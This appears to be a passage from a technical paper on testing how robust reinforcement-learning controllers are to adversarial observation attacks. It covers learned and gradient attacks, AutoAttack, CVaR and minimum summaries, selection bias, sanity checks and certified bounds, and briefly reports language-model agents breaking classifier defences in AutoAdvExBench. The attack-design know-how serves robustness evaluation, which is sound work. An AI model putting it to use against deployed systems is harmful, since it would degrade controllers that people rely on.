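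Learned attacks automate part of the work of adapting an attack to a controller, since they train against the controller under test, and a search over settings automates a little more. But the 2,328 attackers come from only three designs, and every SA-RL and PA-AD attacker among them was trained with PPO. Carlini and colleagues warn that many nearly identical attacks are less useful than a few different ones. Nakanishi and colleagues got far lower returns from some controllers on Walker2d just by training the attackers with SAC.

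Adapting an attack in Tramèr and colleagues' sense would mean studying how the controller's defence works and changing the attack to suit it, which a grid search over learning rates does not do. If the controller has a memory, the attacker should see that memory. If its output is flat around the true reading, the gradient search should start somewhere else. If its critic learned while a simulated attacker was active, the attacker should use that critic, which is how MinQ did more harm to VALT-EPS than four learned attackers did.

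Results from adaptive attacks are hard to compare because two testers will adapt an attack differently. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed collection of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and continue from the best point so far. The third is a different kind of gradient attack, and the fourth searches without gradients. Croce and Hein ran the collection on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, measured a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported.

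One of AutoAttack's objectives could also help against DQNs. A gradient attack on softened action ratings fails if the ratings are so far apart that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein avoid the same problem in classifiers by maximising a ratio:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged. The formula could be applied to a DQN by replacing the scores with its action ratings and the correct class with its preferred action. The size of the game's rewards would then no longer affect the attack. The formula needs at least three actions.

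Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark, but *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains how defences that add dummy classes to the classifier defeat it. AutoAttack tries to give any wrong class the highest score, and the easiest one to raise is a dummy, a prediction that does the defender no harm. MinBest has a similar weakness when it makes a controller switch to a harmless alternative.

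A fixed collection of attacks can still be useful alongside adaptive ones. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best estimate from any attack. A ranking of controllers could similarly list each controller's return under an agreed set of attackers next to the lowest return anyone has found.

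Language models may eventually help adapt attacks to particular defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could break defences of image classifiers without human help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but 13% of those from real research code. An agent with a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defences. These figures date from March 2025 and are too old to show what current models can do.

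### Mean, minimum and CVaR

A tester who runs hundreds of attackers gets hundreds of returns for each controller and has to summarise them. Suppose ten attackers are run against two controllers. Controller A earns a return of 4,000 against nine of them and 100 against the tenth, while controller B earns 3,000 against all ten.

| Summary | Controller A | Controller B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3,610 | 3,000 | A |
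| CVaR, worst 50% | 3,220 | 3,000 | A |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 2,050 | 3,000 | B |
| Minimum | 100 | 3,000 | B |

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average return over the most damaging share of the attackers. If $J_{(1)}\le J_{(2)}\le\dots\le J_{(n)}$ are the returns in order and the share $\alpha$ contains $k=\alpha n$ attackers, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}J_{(i)}.$$

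A share of 100% gives the mean, and a share containing a single attacker gives the minimum.

The mean can hide a collapse in real tests too. Andam and colleagues compared five controllers under 432 PA-AD attackers. The controller with the best mean and median failed catastrophically under some of them, while a lower-ranked one never did. Andam and colleagues recommend using the minimum or CVaR instead, with a small $\alpha$ for safety-critical uses and a larger one where milder attacks also matter. The choice of $\alpha$ affected their results on Walker2d, where Advis beat SA-Reg for values up to 2% but lost to it for larger ones. If $\alpha$ is a share of all 2,328 attackers, 2% is about 47 of them.

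A serious weakness of CVaR is that it depends on how many ineffective attackers the tester includes. Adding ten harmless attackers to the example, with returns of 4,000 for A and 3,500 for B, expands the worst 20% to four attackers and raises A's CVaR from 2,050 to 3,025. B's CVaR is still 3,000, so A moves ahead although neither controller has changed. The minimum stays the same. Only the minimum bounds the worst-case return, while CVaR gives some indication of how easy it is to find a harmful attacker within a particular grid.

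Averaging over episodes can hide failures in the same way, because the interquartile mean that Andam and colleagues use drops the lowest quarter. Suppose an attack makes the robot fall in one episode out of five, and the return is 100 when it falls and 4,000 otherwise. The ordinary mean is 3,220, but the interquartile mean is 4,000, as though the attack had no effect. Reporting the ordinary mean and the share of episodes that end in a fall would reveal these failures.

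Testers of image classifiers often go further and take the minimum separately for each image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends doing this and then averaging over the images. For a controller, the equivalent is to take the lowest return from each starting position under any of the attacks. Suppose one attacker leaves a return of 1,000 from half of the starting positions and 3,000 from the others, and a second attacker does the reverse. Each averages 2,000, but the worst-case return is at most 1,000, because the strongest attack does at least as much harm from every starting position as either of them. If chance also affects what happens after the start, the tester needs several episodes from each position, or the minimum will partly reflect luck.

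### Luck in choosing the strongest attacker

The lowest of many measured returns tends to be too low. Each attacker's average contains some error because it comes from a limited number of episodes, and the attacker that wins is likely to be one whose error was in its favour. This is *selection bias*. If $n$ equally strong attackers have a true average of $\mu$, and each runs for $m$ episodes with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the lowest measured average is typically about

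$$\mu-c_n\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m},$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 attackers, $c_n$ is about 2.51. With a standard deviation of 500 and 50 episodes each, the standard error is 71, so the lowest average falls about 177 points below the truth by chance alone.

The bias is usually smaller in practice, because attackers differ in strength and weak ones rarely rank first by chance. Running more episodes also reduces it. If 2,328 equally strong attackers each ran for 1,000 episodes, the number Andam and colleagues used, a standard deviation of 500 would give a bias of about 55. But several of their Walker2d results have standard deviations near 2,000, which would raise the bias to about 220. Many of the gaps between attacks in their tables are no larger than that. These figures are for ordinary means, and the bias of an interquartile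 mean may differ.

Training more attackers only slightly increases how much luck lowers the best attacker's measured score. If all attackers are equally strong and each is tested for 1,000 episodes with a standard deviation of 500, going from 432 attackers to 1,296 lowers the expected minimum by only about 5 points. PA-AD's larger number of attackers therefore helped it mainly by covering more settings, which is a legitimate way to find a stronger attacker.

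A tester can remove the bias by picking the strongest attacker on one set of episodes, running it again on new ones, and reporting only the average from the new episodes. The attacker's earlier luck does not affect that average. Andam and colleagues do not describe such a retest, which would have added 1,000 episodes per controller to the 2.3 million they ran.

Retesting can save computation if the tester runs fewer episodes at first. Running 2,328 attackers for 50 episodes each, the best 20 for another 1,000 each, and the final choice for 1,000 more takes about 137,000 episodes, 6% of the original number. Most of the attackers would still need training, so the total saving would be smaller.

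A similar bias arises when researchers choose which controller to report, but it makes the controller look more robust than it is. For each defence, Andam and colleagues reported the controller that held up best against the full set of attackers. Some of these may have done well because the attackers trained against them happened to be poor. Running fresh episodes with the same attackers will not correct this, so the tester has to train new attackers against the chosen controller. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* similarly recommends a last adaptive attack once the defence is final, and compares it to evaluating a model on test data.

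### Checking that a learned attack has not failed

First, neither random noise nor any available heuristic attack should do clearly more harm than the attack being tested, given the same budget. SA-RL failed this check on Atari games.

The attack should also grow stronger as the budget $\varepsilon$ increases. Every false reading within 0.05 of the true one is also within 0.1, so the worst-case return cannot rise when the budget does. Carlini and colleagues treat any drop in an attack's success at a larger budget as a likely sign of a flaw. Andam and colleagues report Robust SARSA's results for nine controllers at three budgets each, which gives 18 increases in budget. The return fell after 17 of them and rose by half a point after the other.

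An attack can pass this check without being close to the worst case. On Walker2d, Robust SARSA reduced the Advis controller's return from 3,190 to 1,936 to 910 as the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.075 to 0.1, but SA-RL reduced it to 2,155 at a budget of 0.05. A learned attack that fails the check is easy to fix, because the attacker trained at the smaller budget can be reused at the larger one.

Another check is to give the attacker a very large budget. Carlini and colleagues expect a classifier to do no better than guessing once the attacker can change the image enough. Similarly, an attacker with no limit on its false readings can show a controller the same reading at every step, which gives the controller no information about the system's state. If the controller gets more reward under the learned attack at this budget than it does with a constant reading, something is wrong with the attack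 or its training.

The tester can check whether training got stuck by starting it from a heuristic attack. For SA-RL, the attacker could first learn to imitate Robust SARSA's false readings and then train as usual to lower the return. If it lowers the return clearly more than an attacker trained from scratch, the training from scratch had stopped too soon. Sun and colleagues found that PA-AD begins training about as strong as MaxDiff, so it already has something like this built in.

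Starting the attacker from a single heuristic isn't enough, however. In the version of the two-state task where training gets stuck at a return of 4, MinBest pushes the victim away from state 2 as hard as it can. An attacker that starts from MinBest therefore also gets stuck at 4 and never finds the attack that lowers the return to −6. Starting from an attack that leaves the first state alone would let it learn what it can do in state 2.

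Several other checks reuse work that the tester has already done or need only small tasks:

- **Longer training.** Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps in a gradient attack to see whether it improves. For a learned attack, the tester can double the training time of the few strongest attackers.
- **Attackers trained on other controllers.** If an attacker trained against a different controller does more harm, the one trained against this controller was poor. Pan and colleagues found a case of this among power-grid controllers.
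- **Controllers known to be weak.** An attack that leaves an undefended controller unharmed probably has an error in its code.
- **Tasks with a known answer.** In a small grid world the tester can calculate the worst-case return exactly and see whether the learned attack reaches it.

Carlini and colleagues say that even a useless defence could satisfy their whole checklist. Similarly, an attack can pass all of these checks and still miss an important failure in the controller.

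### Guaranteed lower bounds

To prove that a controller achieves some minimum return, a tester needs a method that covers all permitted false readings at once. The usual first step is to bound the output of the controller's network. *Interval bound propagation* starts with the range of each reading, from $s_i-\varepsilon$ to $s_i+\varepsilon$, and computes a range of possible values after each layer. The final range always contains the true output.

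The range is often much too wide, because the method ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose two units in a network both copy the same input, which can lie between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −2 to 2. More elaborate methods track some of these dependencies and give tighter ranges.

Calculating such bounds takes little computing time for a small network. For a network with two layers of 64 units, Andam and colleagues spent about 0.6 of the 2.2 hours of SA-Reg's training on HalfCheetah calculating them. By comparison, attacking one controller with all 2,328 attackers took 1,382 processor hours. Carlini and colleagues note that exact proofs for larger networks, even those of modest size, often need more computing power than is available.

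Andam and colleagues also measured how loose the bounds are. During training, they compared the calculated limit on how far a false reading could change the controller's output with the largest change that a ten-step gradient search found. The limit was far larger. Part of the gap arose because the search missed larger changes that a different method found in a single step. The true maximum lies between the search result and the limit.

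The tester still has to turn bounds on the controller's output into a bound on the return. This is easy if the output bounds prove that no permitted reading can change any action during an episode, as Zhang and colleagues showed for one of their Pong controllers. The attacked episode then has the same return as the ordinary one. But such a proof covers only the episodes tested, and it rarely works for a controller like Walker2d's, whose forces shift slightly with almost any change in the readings. Once an action can change, the robot may enter states that the tester never checked.

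In a small task the tester can work through all the states. In the original two-state task, the attacker can move $p_1$ anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0 and $p_2$ from 0.2 to 1.0, which gives a worst-case return of −6. Suppose the calculated ranges are a little too wide, with $p_1$ from 0.5 to 1.0 and $p_2$ from 0.1 to 1.0. The lowest return within them is

$$4+1.0\times(20\times0.1-14)=-8.$$

Given only this bound and the result of MinBest, a tester knows that the worst-case return lies between −8 and −2. A stronger attack would lower the upper end of this range, and a tighter bound would raise the lower end.

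That is impossible for Walker2d. WocaR-RL trains an extra critic, but this critic only estimates the return under attack, and its estimate can be too high or too low.

A theorem avoids the problem by using a single constant for everything that might happen after an action changes. In their paper on regularization, Andam and colleagues prove that

$$J_{\text{wc}}(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi)-\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{wc}})[s]\big],$$

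where $\pi_{\text{wc}}$ is the controller's behaviour under the strongest attack, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how far its action probabilities in state $s$ differ from normal. The strongest attack is unknown, but bounds on the network's output can limit how large this difference could be.

The inequality improves on the theorem that Zhang and colleagues used to justify MaxDiff because it averages over the states the controller visits when it isn't under attack, rather than depending on the most fragile state. Andam and colleagues also correct an error in that theorem's constant, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the correction only changes it from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward.

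The guarantee is therefore still almost always useless. Even for a controller that earns the largest possible reward at every step, guaranteeing half of the discounted return requires an average $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ of at most $50/20{,}000=0.0025$. For a joint whose force follows a normal distribution, any false reading must typically move the mean by no more than about 0.6% of the standard deviation. If the controller always takes its preferred action, as the robot controllers in these tests did, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ equals 1 whenever the action changes, and the guaranteed return is then below the lowest possible return.

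Andam and colleagues prove two further bounds, which use advantages in place of some of the rewards. The constants in these bounds are also large because they still have $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator. Andam and colleagues design training methods based on these theorems, then measure the trained controllers' robustness with attacks.

One of these methods, RaC-SA, sets a limit on the share of its return that a controller may lose under attack. The limit is not guaranteed to hold, because the training procedure drops one term of the bound and estimates the largest reward from observed episodes. The reported Walker2d controller was trained with a limit of 10%, but its return fell by 33% under the strongest attack, from 5,763 to 3,866. The Hopper controller had a limit of 20% and lost 53%. These figures are not exactly comparable with the limits, which apply to discounted return, because they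 are undiscounted totals.
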